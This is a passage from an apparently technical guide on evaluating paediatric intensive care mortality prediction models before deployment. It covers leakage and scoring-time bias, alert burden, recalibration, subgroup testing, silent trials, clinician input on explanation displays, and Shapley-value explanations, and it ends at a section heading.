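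Fixing the scoring times in advance matters because a test can flatter a model badly when the outcome decides at which point the analyst scores each child. A model from 2020 is a clear case. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, built a mortality model at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, training it on admissions from 2015 and testing it on admissions from 2016. For children who died, the model used data up to 24 hours before death. For survivors, it used everything up to discharge. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.78. (That curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. A worthless model scores about the death rate, so 0.78 is very high.)

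The test therefore compared children one day from death with children about to go home, a distinction clinicians can make without help. The candidate inputs also included length of stay and where in the hospital the child had been, both of which can be quite different by the day of discharge.

An invented example shows how much the AUROC can depend on when the children are scored. The model has a single input, whether the child is on a ventilator. If all children are scored 24 hours after admission, when 90% of those who will die and 40% of those who will survive are ventilated, the AUROC is 0.75. If the same model instead scores survivors at discharge, when 2% are ventilated, and the other children 24 hours before death, when 90% are ventilated, the AUROC is 0.94.

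Counting back from the end of the stay also inflated the measured performance of the Los Angeles network, though by less. Barda and colleagues say they did not try to find the best model, because they were studying how to display explanations. The 0.94 is a problem only if a reader takes it as a forecast of performance at the bedside.

A replay can also go wrong through data leakage, where information about the test patients gets into the training data. This happens easily in intensive care because one child can supply hundreds of rows of data. If the analyst splits the rows at random, the same child ends up in both the training and test sets. *Data pipeline quality* (van Twist, van Winden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of algorithms that use continuous monitoring data in PICUs. Nineteen used separate data for development and testing, and nine of those had leakage. The median study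 had 90 patients, and only one of the 31 included an external validation.

The same danger applies when a unit recalibrates a model on its own records and then reports how well it fits those same records. The simplest protection is to split the records by date. The analyst recalibrates the model on the earlier years, tests it on the latest year, and excludes from the test any child who also appears in the earlier records.

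### Counting the flags

Suppose the unit admits 1,000 children a year and 25 of them die. The model scores each child once, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 20 of the 25 who die and about 98 of the 975 survivors (10%). So 20 of 118 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 17%.

The sensitivity is uncertain because it rests on only 25 deaths. With 20 of the 25 flagged, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%, so a year of data is too little to tell whether the model misses one death in ten or nearly four in ten.

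The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so a value from one hospital can't be assumed to hold at another. Strutz and colleagues found that, at their new hospital, the boosted trees gave six alerts for each true case at 80% sensitivity. There, 6.1% of children had a critical event, compared with 2.0% at one of the training hospitals. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would give about 17 alerts for each true case at that training hospital.

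Repeated scoring produces many more false alarms. If the average stay is three days, a model that rescores every three hours computes an average of 24 scores per child. This example assumes that each score has the same 90% specificity.

| | Scored once | Scored every three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scores computed for survivors in a year | 975 | 23,400 |
| False flags in a year | 98 | 2,340 |
| False flags in a week | 2 | 45 |
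| Specificity needed to keep false flags at 98 a year | 90% | 99.6% |

Such a unit has about eight children at a time. Forty-five false flags a week is about three per twelve-hour shift, which would take a doctor half an hour at ten minutes each. Raising the threshold until specificity reaches 99.6% would bring the number of false flags back down, but the model would then miss many more of the deaths.

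The total is 2,340 false flags whether they fall on a few children or many. If the same survivors stay above the threshold throughout, 98 children account for all the false flags. If each score erred independently of the last, about 900 of the 975 survivors would set off a false flag at some point. Real data fall somewhere in between, and the unit can find out where only by replaying the score on its own patients. It needs to know this to choose a remedy, because a rule that silences repeat flags for twelve hours helps a great deal when the same children stay above the threshold and less when the flags are scattered.

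Published alert counts often omit repeated alerts for the same child. The six alerts per true case come from each child's highest score during the admission, so a child who crossed the threshold thirty times counts once. The outcome is also much rarer at any one moment than over a whole stay. In the data Strutz and colleagues used to train their models, only 0.5% of 12-hour periods contained a critical event. At 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 4% of flagged periods would contain one.

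*Accelerating health system innovation* describes how developers at Duke University's innovation institute judge a model by the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each one, along with sensitivity and positive predictive value. A unit can calculate the number per shift from its replay and discuss it with the people who would have to respond to the alerts.

### Recalibrating to local mortality

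A model trained where more children die will often predict too many deaths in a unit where fewer do. If the base rate is the only difference, a short calculation corrects it. The analyst converts the prediction to odds, multiplies by the ratio of the two hospitals' odds of death, and converts back:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{local}} = \text{odds}_{\text{model}} \times \frac{m_{\text{local}}/(1-m_{\text{local}})}{m_{\text{train}}/(1-m_{\text{train}})}$$

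where $m$ is the share of children who die. Take a prediction of 40% from a hospital with 5% mortality, and a unit with 2.5%. The prediction's odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. The odds of death are 0.0256 in the unit and 0.0526 at the training hospital, a ratio of 0.487. The corrected odds are 0.325, which is a risk of about 25%. In a logistic model such as PIM3, this is the same as subtracting 0.72 from L for every child.

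The correction doesn't change how the children are ranked, so a threshold of 40% on the old scale flags the same children as a threshold of 25% on the new one. Recalibration therefore makes the predicted risks more accurate but doesn't remove any false flags unless the unit also moves its threshold higher up the ranking.

The formula assumes that only the base rate, the proportion of children who die, differs between the hospitals. The children who die must look alike in both, and so must the survivors. This assumption often fails. Suppose mortality in the unit is lower because it also takes many children overnight after routine surgery. Those children lower the average, but a child with septic shock is in as much danger as a similar child at the training hospital, so a prediction of 40% should stay at 40%. The formula would wrongly lower it to 25%.

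The analyst can quickly check whether the model needs correcting by adding up its uncorrected predictions for 1,000 local children, 25 of whom died. If the total is about 25, the model already accounts for the milder patients and needs no correction. If the total is well over 25, the model does need correcting, though this particular correction may not be the right one.

Other differences also violate the assumption, but no single multiplier can correct for them. One hospital may be much better than another at treating heart failure but no better at treating sepsis. Doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment earlier at one hospital than at another. One hospital may count only deaths in the unit, while the other counts all deaths before discharge. Their laboratories may run different tests. In Sweden, for example, PIM3 overpredicted deaths by a much larger factor among lower-risk children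 than overall, so a correction that fixed the total would still predict far too many deaths in that group.

For that reason it is usually better to fit the correction to local outcomes than to derive it from two mortality rates. The analyst fits a small logistic regression with the model's own output as the only input:

$$L_{\text{new}} = a + b \, L_{\text{model}}$$

The constant $a$ moves all the predictions up or down. The slope $b$ spreads them out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1. Pulling them together is the usual correction for a model that has fitted its training data too closely. For a dynamic model, the analyst should also check each day of the stay separately, because the slope can change during the stay, as it did for the national version of the Criticality Index-Mortality.

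One year of deaths provides little data, even for this. If a model predicts 25 deaths and exactly 25 occur, the result is still compatible with a true ratio of observed to predicted deaths from about 0.65 to 1.48. A unit of this size might reasonably adjust only the constant after one year and wait until it has three or four years of data before relying on an estimated slope, accepting that the older records reflect older practice.

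### Subgroups, and why small numbers defeat the test

A score can be well calibrated on average but wrong for particular groups of children. Checks need to cover groups defined by at least age, diagnosis, ethnicity and chronic illness, because the score's errors can differ between them.

Age matters because normal values change quickly in the first years of life. Diagnosis matters because a good overall AUROC may come mostly from telling diagnostic groups apart. A model may reliably give children with leukaemia higher risk scores than children recovering from planned surgery, but still be poor at distinguishing which children with leukaemia will die. The analyst should therefore compute the AUROC within each large diagnostic group. Chronic illness changes what a reading means, since a child with some unrepaired heart defects may have an oxygen saturation of 80% even when well.

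Records of chronic illness also differ in quality. The boosted trees use the number of earlier comorbidities, which Strutz and colleagues took from diagnosis codes at past visits. Half of the admissions at the new hospital had none on record, compared with about three-quarters and four-fifths at the two training hospitals. The new hospital may have had sicker children or fuller records. A child on a first visit has no recorded comorbidities, even if chronically ill, so a subgroup test should separate children who have no chronic illness from children who have no history at that hospital.

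The two hospitals' patients differed most in ethnicity. Black children made up about 60% of admissions at the Chicago hospital that supplied the training data, and about 10% at the new hospital. Strutz and colleagues tested the score in subgroups defined by age, comorbidities and whether the admission fell before or during the pandemic, but left fairness across patient groups to later work.

A single unit has too few deaths to test the model reliably in a small ethnic group. Suppose that one group makes up 10% of the 1,000 admissions and has the same mortality as the rest, so that two or three of its children die each year. If three die and the model flagged two of them, the sensitivity is 67%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 94%. Now suppose the model flags 80% of the children who die in the majority group but only 60% in the smaller one, which would be a serious failing. The unit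 would need about 40 deaths in the smaller group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take sixteen years at the present rate.

An analyst learns almost nothing from a result of "no significant difference between groups" in such a test. It is more honest to report the number of deaths in each group alongside the interval, so that readers can see how wide the interval is.

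Some checks work even with few deaths because they rely on survivors. The smaller group has about 98 surviving children a year, and if the model falsely flags 10 of them, its specificity is 90%, with an interval from about 82% to 94%. That is precise enough to show whether the model raises many more false alarms in one group. The analyst can also compare how often inputs are missing and how often the model can't produce a score. Checking for missed deaths requires pooling records with other PICUs, and even a large dataset may contain few deaths in one group. At the new hospital in the American study, 41,649 admissions included only 41 deaths among children with a critical event. About five of those deaths would have been among Black children if their share of deaths matched their share of critical events.

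### The Toronto protocol for a silent trial

A replay uses tidy records, so only a live run can show how the model performs when data arrive late, out of order, or not at all. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a detailed plan for a live run in a 42-bed PICU at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The paper is a protocol and reports no trial results. The unit has around 200 admissions a month, so the planned six months could cover up to 1,200 children.

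The Toronto model estimates the risk of deterioration, not death. Its developers trained it on cardiac arrests as a stand-in, because nobody records "deterioration" as an event. It uses ten signals from the bedside monitor over the last ten minutes and updates every minute.

The computer stores each prediction with its time and the device it came from. The team logs every system failure, looks for its cause, and measures how long the data take to arrive. In an early test the median delay was under five seconds, but one message in ten took more than a minute. A delay that long would hardly matter for a score that updates every three hours, but it makes predictions stale in a model that updates every minute. Before going live, the team also runs old signals through the new system and compares the output with that of the original program to catch mistakes made in rewriting the code.

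Clinicians then judge individual cases in a fixed sequence:

1. A medical trainee walks to the bed and scans a code fixed there, which opens that child's page on a tablet. This ensures that the trainee is looking at the child and not only at the chart.
2. The trainee places the child in a broad risk category. The model's estimate is still hidden.
3. The tablet shows the model's estimates over time, and the trainee drags the latest one to the level that seems right.
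4. The trainee writes down the reasons. Colleagues can read these notes later.

The trainees work in the unit but are not directly responsible for patients while they take part. Tonekaboni and colleagues use the difference between the judgements in steps 2 and 3 to measure how far the model's output sways people. The notes help explain the large disagreements. They may show, for instance, that the model regularly misses one kind of complication. The team also compares performance by age group and by the family's first language, and checks whether it changes over the six months.

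The notes also matter because some flags that look false are dangers that the staff noticed and dealt with. If the record shows that the child didn't arrest, the flag counts as an error, but a clinician who was at the bedside can say that the child had been about to arrest.

The protocol measures the model's performance against the trainee's corrected estimate from step 3, which the trainee gives after seeing the model's answer. If people tend to move towards that answer, the model will seem more accurate than it is. Anyone copying this design should use the estimate from step 2 instead, because it is a fairer comparison. A team testing a mortality score has an even better standard, because it can wait and see which children die. It should still collect the clinicians' first estimates, since a score that only repeats what the bedside doctor already thought adds little.

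The arrangement is also not entirely silent, because a trainee who opens the page of an apparently stable child and finds a steep rise in risk will want to tell someone. If the trainee does, the trial has changed that child's care, but keeping quiet may leave a real danger unreported. The unit needs a rule for this before the first scan. A sensible rule is that trainees report anything they observe in the child, as they would on any shift, and that the team records each report and analyses those children separately.

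### Later guidance and a pass mark

The Toronto protocol sets no minimum performance for the model, and later guidance has not supplied one. *CANAIRI* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) announced an international group that is writing guidance on silent trials. According to the group's commentary, *Artificial intelligence in context*, such a trial can settle not only how accurate the model is but also whether the hospital can run the system at all, where to set the risk thresholds, how the output would fit into the day's work, and whether the model is fair to local patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review from adult cardiology, adds that the developers should lock the model before the trial starts and that the team should count how often it is applied to patients it was not built to handle.

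No agreed standard for silent evaluation exists yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods still vary, and it cites another 2026 review that found no formal guidance. McCradden, who leads the international group, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Some children's hospitals have already begun silent trials of prediction models. *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI* reports that SickKids in Toronto has put four models into such trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently on 1,052 admissions to the heart services at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London between January and June 2024. That model predicted length of stay, which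 is eventually known for every admission, so the outcomes needed to check it accumulate far faster than deaths would.

That difference limits how strict a pass mark can be. In six months the example unit would see 12 or 13 deaths. If 12 children died and the model flagged 10, its sensitivity would lie between 55% and 95%. If it predicted 12.5 deaths, anything from 6 to 20 actual deaths would be consistent with good calibration. So the silent trial can reveal that a model is badly wrong, but the main evidence on missed deaths has to come from the replay, which covers more years. The silent trial should focus on what can be measured well in six months.

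The unit should write down its criteria before the trial starts. The criteria below would be reasonable for a score meant to prompt reviews, but the figures are working judgements that each unit should debate.

- The software delivered at least 95% of the scheduled scores within 15 minutes of the due time.
- It could score nearly every child, and no group of children went without a score much more often than the others.
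- The flags per shift stayed below a limit agreed beforehand with the doctors and nurses who would answer them.
- At least half of the correct flags came before staff had stepped up treatment or monitoring.
- Some of the correct flags were for children whom the clinicians' own first estimate had placed at low risk.
- The live scores matched a later replay of the same children. A mismatch means that the live data feed differs from the stored records, and that the replay's accuracy figures may not apply.

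Failing one of these need not end the project. A late laboratory feed, for example, can be simple to fix. But if the developers retrain the model or the unit changes its threshold in response to the results, the data from those six months count as development data, and the changed version needs another silent run on new patients.

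## Finding out what clinicians need in order to check a prediction

A silent trial shows how often a model is right over hundreds of children. A nurse or doctor looking at one flagged child must decide whether this prediction rests on correct, relevant data and deserves any weight. This verification depends on what the screen shows besides the percentage, which developers usually choose themselves. In 2020, Barda and colleagues objected that developers rarely share the knowledge and background of the people who will use an explanation, so they asked staff at a PICU what it should show.

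### Five questions and five prototypes

The Pittsburgh team's framework is a list of questions to answer before anyone designs a screen. For their mortality model, the first answers came from the literature and their own experience:

- **Who will use it?** Critical care staff with varying clinical experience and little knowledge of statistical models.
- **When and where?** In a busy unit, with little time and a constant need for current information.
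- **Why?** To verify single predictions and to learn something that helps with a decision. (People also seek explanations to improve a model or to check that it meets a legal or ethical standard.)
- **What should it contain?** The inputs that pushed this child's prediction up or down, without the model's inner workings.
- **How should it look?** The team had options but little evidence, and left this to the staff.

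The answers to the first three questions limit the answers to the last two. "Who" covers a person's role at that moment as well as their job title. For example, a doctor may want to inspect the whole model while helping to build it, but want just one line about one child during a night shift.

The team then built five prototypes that differed in their feature explanations, which showed how much each input raised or lowered one prediction. All the explanations were computed with a common method called SHAP. Each prototype also had the same supporting material: the child's age and other basic details, current diagnoses, a table of the raw values behind the inputs, and a plot of laboratory results and vital signs over time.

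| Prototype | Inputs shown | Arrangement | Risk expressed as | Chart | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One by one | No grouping | Odds | Tornado plot | Number of inputs |
| 2 | Grouped by test or vital sign | Raising or lowering risk | Probability | Tornado plot | Number of groups, level of detail |
| 3 | Grouped by test or vital sign | Raising or lowering risk | Probability | Force plot | Nothing |
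| 4 | One by one | Raising or lowering risk | Probability | Tornado plot | Number of inputs |
| 5 | Grouped by test or vital sign | Raising or lowering risk, and by type of assessment | Probability | Tornado plot | Number of groups, level of detail |

A tornado plot is a bar chart with the largest effects at the top. A force plot lines up all the effects in a single horizontal band.

Between March and June 2019, 21 members of staff discussed the prototypes in three focus groups (Barda, 2019, *Design and Evaluation of User-Centered Explanations for Machine Learning Model Predictions*). One group had five doctors, another had eight doctors, and the third had eight nurses. Nine of the 13 doctors were attending physicians, the most senior grade, and the others were still in training. Each session lasted about 90 minutes. Participants filled in a short questionnaire on their background, spent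 half an hour discussing how the team had built the model, reviewed the prototypes for 50 minutes, and then ranked the design options.

Their knowledge of machine learning varied widely. Of the 20 who answered the question, 11 had never heard of it or knew little more than the term. Yet six had helped to develop a risk prediction model, which is probably a much larger share than in most units.

### What the nurses and doctors asked for

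All participants compared the model's explanations with their own medical knowledge. One found a prediction credible because the child had breathing problems and kidney injury, which seemed to them to indicate a higher risk. Another was suspicious of a mean arterial pressure of 250 because it seemed physiologically impossible. Participants who knew more about modelling also asked how the developers had selected the patients, whether the model accounted for charting errors, and whether it was better than PRISM.

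The clinicians differed more in what they hoped to learn. Doctors wanted help deciding whom to see first. One described a morning round that starts with new patients and those on heart-lung support, then continues in a more or less random order. Doctors also hoped the model would draw attention to a sick child or a worrying result they had overlooked.

Nurses wanted to know when a child's condition had changed in a way that mattered, and to have something to show a doctor. One nurse described meeting resistance "all the time" when raising a concern, and said another number might help. But the nurses had also had bad experiences with automated warnings. An existing sepsis screen went off every time a nurse recorded vital signs, or every two hours, and each alert required a doctor to come to the bed, which increasingly irritated the doctors. A mortality score that staff use as grounds for a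 call could cause the same irritation if most of its flags are false.

All the participants wanted risk shown as a percentage, and one took out a calculator to convert the odds used in one prototype. They also all wanted related inputs grouped together, so that blood pressure appears once instead of as five separate items.

Their other requests concerned the information around the explanation:

- **Baseline risk.** Participants wanted the unit's average in a prominent place, to compare with the child's own risk.
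- **Trends in the risk.** A child whose score has been high for days may need less urgent attention than one whose lower score has just started to climb. Most of the requests for this came from nurses.
- **Raw values.** One input read "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. The label doesn't show whether it rose by 0.4 or by 2. Participants wanted the current value, the lowest value and the exact rise, with a plainer label.
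- **Current treatments.** A low coma score raises the predicted risk, but it means much less in a child whom staff have sedated and paralysed. The Pittsburgh model had no drugs among its inputs, so only the clinician could make this correction.

Several participants also wanted to know what they could do to lower the risk. Others warned that a feature explanation can't answer this, because it shows which inputs the model used, not what to treat. For example, stopping a sedative might raise the child's coma score and so reduce the predicted risk without making the child any safer. Participants therefore considered training essential, though nobody asked for the warning to appear on the screen.

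The two professions also seemed to want different formats. Nurses tended to prefer a simple, fixed display arranged by type of assessment, with laboratory tests in one place and physical findings in another. Doctors tended to prefer a display they could explore, but did not agree on the type of chart or its arrangement. The nurses' answers are hard to interpret because they never saw a prototype that combined the features they said they preferred. The only fixed display used a force plot, which they found harder to read than a tornado plot, and the only display arranged by type of assessment was adjustable.

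### The final display

The revised screen shows the predicted risk and the baseline risk at the top, both as percentages. A tornado plot of grouped inputs appears below them on the left. Hovering over a group shows its individual inputs in plain terms, such as "Cr has increased since minimum value". The user can scroll to see smaller effects or show only one kind of input, such as laboratory tests.

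A table under the plot lists each input with its raw value, the direction of any trend and its contribution to the risk. Two plots on the right show results over time and mark the exact points that the model used. Selecting a bar in the tornado plot highlights the matching rows in the table and loads that child's results into the time plot. A doctor who doubts a blood pressure can therefore go from the explanation to the suspect reading in one step, which is probably the display's most useful feature for verification.

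The display omits two things clinicians asked for. It does not show treatments, because the designers assumed it would sit inside an electronic record that already shows them. This saves space, but the doctor must look elsewhere to learn that a child with a low coma score is sedated. A line listing sedatives, paralysing drugs and breathing support would take up little space. The display also does not show how the risk changes over time, because the team set out to explain single predictions.

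Barda writes that the final design is for doctors, because nurses found trends more useful than a single explained prediction. She left a nurses' display for later work. A hospital that copies this screen for the whole unit would give nurses a tool she did not design for them.

### Interviews in Toronto and Bristol

Two other research groups asked intensive care staff similar questions. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Toronto children's hospital that later drew up the silent-trial protocol. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half of the ten were still in training. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm warning that a patient might have a cardiac arrest within minutes, when they had suspected nothing. The emergency staff considered a tool that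 ranked arriving patients by urgency.

Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held two online group interviews of about 35 minutes each with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. Much of the discussion was about when a patient can leave intensive care, and one of the two example patients was 32 years old, so the study is less direct evidence about a mortality score for children.

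In all three cities, clinicians wanted a short summary first, and they wanted to see which facts about this patient contributed to the output and what had changed over time. One Bristol doctor asked for a layered system, much like the Pittsburgh display, that avoids overloading users by showing more detail only when they click. Another suggested grouping the reasons by organ system because doctors already add up a patient's problems that way. Some Pittsburgh participants had also asked for larger groups, or for a sentence like one a colleague might say.

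All three studies also found that the record leaves out things clinicians need. In Pittsburgh, the missing information was mainly about treatment. In Bristol, it was what a person learns at the bedside, such as how the patient looks and behaves. Toronto's clinicians wanted to know what information the model had lacked. They did not expect perfect predictions and would accept a model's weaknesses if they understood where it was likely to fail.

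The studies differ on how much explanation is useful. Some Pittsburgh participants wanted to change an input and see how the predicted risk changed. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that when intensive care staff have very little time to act, such "what if" explanations only add to their mental load. Their intensive care participants also saw little use for examples of similar past patients, though they thought these could help with a difficult diagnosis. Much of the difference is probably due to the situations participants imagined. In Toronto the alarm gave staff a few minutes to act, whereas the Pittsburgh doctors were thinking largely about preparing for a ward round. A unit that wants to use one score for both alarms and ward rounds may need a separate display for each.

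The Toronto clinicians also asked how certain each prediction was, far more insistently than the Pittsburgh clinicians did. Some suggested showing alerts only when the prediction was very certain. The final Pittsburgh display gives the risk as a single percentage.

The findings conflict most sharply over whether a system should recommend actions. Staff in Pittsburgh wanted information they could act on, and Barda and colleagues suggested that recommended actions might help. A doctor in Bristol was "really uncomfortable" with a system that recommended an action, and preferred to see the data and decide. Another participant thought that staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". Even a list of options worried one doctor, who thought they might consider the three on the screen and forget a fourth.

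For a mortality score, the Bristol view is safer to follow, because the model predicts which children are likely to die but not which treatment would save them. A display can still prompt staff to act by showing a result that needs checking. For example, a nurse could pass on "Creatinine has doubled since yesterday; last measured at 06:00" in a call to a doctor, and the message contains no treatment advice.

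### What surveys of trust add

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but the two recent ones below asked about AI in general. Al-Sofyani (2025), in *Role of artificial intelligence in pediatric intensive care*, surveyed 44 people involved in PICU care at one hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, including 29 nurses and 11 doctors. Of the respondents, 77.3% partially trusted decisions made by AI in managing PICU patients, 13.6% trusted them completely and 9.1% were sceptical.

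We can infer little from this about trust in a mortality score. "Partial" trust could mean checking every prediction or ignoring only the odd ones, and a cautious person might choose that answer for almost any new device. The article is also inconsistent about how much the respondents knew about AI. It gives 59.1% both as the share with no familiarity with AI and as the share with a solid understanding of it, while one of its tables implies that about two-thirds were familiar with it. The figures therefore can't show whether people who know more about AI trust it more.

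In early 2025, Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Of these, 39 worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency departments. Twelve were nurses. Respondents rated their trust in AI recommendations on a five-point scale for four kinds of patient. For a stable ward patient, 75% trusted the recommendations somewhat or strongly, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% each for a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The last three figures did not differ significantly, so trust was lower for patients who were not stable but about the same across those three groups.

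Darla and colleagues suggest testing a gradual introduction that starts with less sick patients, where trust is highest. That may suit a whole hospital, but it offers little to a PICU, where nearly all patients need close attention. A warning also adds least for stable patients. It makes more sense to start by using the model for a low-risk task, such as deciding the order in which patients are seen on the ward round.

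Antibiotic selection was the most popular use for AI in the survey, chosen by 41 of 57 clinicians. But when five doctors and advanced practice providers worked through a case of septic shock, they were sceptical about using AI to choose antibiotics in an uncomplicated case or to decide on the first fluids. They were more open to it for harder, later decisions, such as which drug to use to support blood pressure. A clinician's general rating of trust in AI evidently doesn't predict what they will accept in a particular case.

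The survey did support the interviews on explanation. Every respondent rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI reaches its outputs increases their trust. But a useful explanation should make a clinician trust a wrong prediction less, and neither survey covered this.

Eleven of the Atlanta clinicians, six of them nurses, also compared mock alerts about the choice of intravenous fluid. Ten preferred an alert that let them opt in to the recommendation. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the evidence, and eight preferred wording that did not mention AI. A unit should still tell staff that a mortality score comes from AI, because they can't check a prediction properly without knowing that a model produced it.

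### How far to rely on these answers

The samples are small and made up of people who were easy to reach. In Pittsburgh, a researcher on the study recruited participants through professional contacts. The Toronto participants were already familiar with clinical machine learning, and the Bristol group included no consultants, the most senior doctors. In Atlanta, invitations went out too widely for a response rate to be calculated, and several of the researchers were involved in a trial of the alert that the mock-ups were based on. Staff who dislike such tools or have little free time are probably under-represented in all of these studies.

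Small groups also miss some needs. If one nurse in ten has a particular need, there is a 43% chance that none of eight nurses chosen at random will have it. With 20 nurses, the chance falls to 12%. Percentages from small groups are also very imprecise. Seven out of 11 clinicians wanted a fuller explanation, but the true share among similar clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

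The differences between nurses and doctors in Pittsburgh need particular caution because all the nurses attended the same session. One persuasive speaker could have swayed the whole group, and there was no second group of nurses for comparison. The broad difference is still plausible because a nurse watches one or two children and has to call someone, whereas a doctor divides attention among many. The evidence for the reported preferences about charts is much weaker.

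None of these participants was using a live tool, so they had no other alarms to answer and faced no consequences from a false prediction. People are also poor judges of what will help them. When Barda later tested the final display with 15 doctors in a laboratory, they rated it much higher than the same score shown without explanations, but she found no significant effect on their decisions. The test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

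The Pittsburgh and Toronto studies are also limited by their age. They date from 2019, when a quarter of the Pittsburgh respondents had never heard of machine learning. By early 2025, 39% of the Atlanta respondents had used AI in clinical practice. Clinicians probably still need to see raw blood pressures, but their views on what to explain about the model, and how, may have changed.

These studies are therefore useful for finding things to try, but they are a poor basis for a final design. The requests for raw values, treatments and baseline risk deserve the most confidence because each has a clear clinical reason, regardless of how many people asked for it.

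### Repeating the exercise in another hospital

A unit can do this work in a few weeks while the silent trial is running. The plan below keeps the 90-minute session from Pittsburgh and changes the parts that made its results hard to interpret. The numbers in the plan are working judgements.

A good plan is to hold two sessions with nurses and two with doctors, with about six people in each. If a difference between the professions appears in both pairs of groups, it is less likely to come from one talkative participant. Separate sessions also let nurses speak freely about doctors who resist being called. A fifth session should then bring together some people from each group, because the score will often pass from a nurse to a doctor and both have to understand it.

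Participants should come from the staff rota, including nights and weekends, and have paid time to attend. The groups should include a newly qualified nurse, a nurse in charge of shifts, trainee doctors, consultants and at least one person known to dislike alerts. Staff who manage ventilators or check drug doses should also take part, since they will notice errors that others miss. Someone who did not build the model should lead the discussion.

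Use real cases from the replay, with the children's identities removed. Four are enough for one session:

- a child who died and whom the model flagged in good time
- a survivor whom the model flagged wrongly
- a child who died without ever being flagged
- a child whose high score rests on a misleading value, such as a low coma score under sedation.

Clinicians should see each case first without the score, then with only the score added, and finally with the explanation and supporting data as well. The questions below draw on the Toronto interviews and the problems that came up in Pittsburgh.

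| Question | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|
| What worries you about this child, and what would you look at next? | Which data belong beside the score |
| The score is higher than you expected. What would you check first? | What the first screen must show |
| Does anything here make you doubt the prediction? | Whether staff can find a misleading value |
| What would you do in the next ten minutes? | Whether the score has a use at this point |
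| What would you say if you called a colleague about it? | How to word the summary |
| When would this be a nuisance? | When to silence or delay it |
| If you could keep only one of these additions, which would it be? | What to leave out |

Researchers should ask clinicians what they would do before asking what they prefer, since people who have just praised a display may feel obliged to say they would use it. When comparing designs, researchers should change one feature at a time and vary the order between groups. The Atlanta mock-ups changed several features at once and always appeared in the same order, so nobody can tell which feature people liked.

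Observers should also record what participants do, such as which results each person opens, how long it takes them to find the misleading value, and how many people never find it. If most participants praise the tornado plot but go straight to the table of raw values, the table should come first. Two people should read every transcript independently. In Pittsburgh, the second analyst coded only one of the three transcripts before the two analysts agreed on a final scheme.

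If nurses and doctors still want different things at the end, the software can open on a different view for each, using the same data. A nurse's view might show one child's risk over the past day, what has changed since the last update, and a short summary to read out on the telephone. A doctor's view might list all the children in the unit by risk, with the full explanation available for each child. Nurses and doctors should be able to open each other's views so that both can look at the same screen during a call.

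## Explaining a prediction, and whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The bars in the Pittsburgh displays came from SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is one player's share of winnings that several players earned together. In a prediction, an input's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the child's predicted risk and the average for a chosen reference group.

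### Dividing 38 points between two inputs

In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of death from two inputs, the coma score and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. With neither value, the model can give only the reference group's average risk, 2%. It gives 12% with the coma score alone, 8% with lactate alone, and 40% with both.

How much an input adds depends on whether the model already has the other one. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

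| Order | Points added by coma score | Points added by lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score first | 12 − 2 = 10 | 40 − 12 = 28 |
| Lactate first | 40 − 8 = 32 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Average | 21 | 17 |

The two contributions sum to 38 points, the full rise from 2% to 40%. Ang, Nambiar and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator*, give the general formula for a model with $p$ inputs:

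$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs through every set of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

Each extra input doubles the number of sets. The Los Angeles network has 430 inputs, so the number of predictions needed for an exact calculation would have 130 digits. Software therefore takes a random sample of the sets or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model. Sampling can make the bars differ slightly between two runs on the same child.

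The invented case also shows that subtracting an input's Shapley contribution can give the wrong risk. Alone, the coma score adds 10 percentage points and the other input adds 6, but together they add 38. The Shapley rule splits the extra 22 points equally, 11 to each input, which brings the coma score's contribution to 21. If a doctor learns that the child is sedated and wants to disregard the coma score, subtracting its 21 points from 40% leaves 19%, but the model's prediction without the score is 8%. A display that invites clinicians to discount an input should recompute the risk without it.

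Much of the apparent extra danger in combining the coma score and lactate comes from the percentage scale. On the log-odds scale that logistic models use, the coma score alone adds 1.90 and lactate alone adds 1.45, for a sum of 3.35. The two together add 3.49, so their effects are nearly additive on that scale. Clinicians prefer percentages, but a percentage chart can make two ordinary warning signs seem to interact in an unusual way.

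### What a large contribution doesn't tell the clinician

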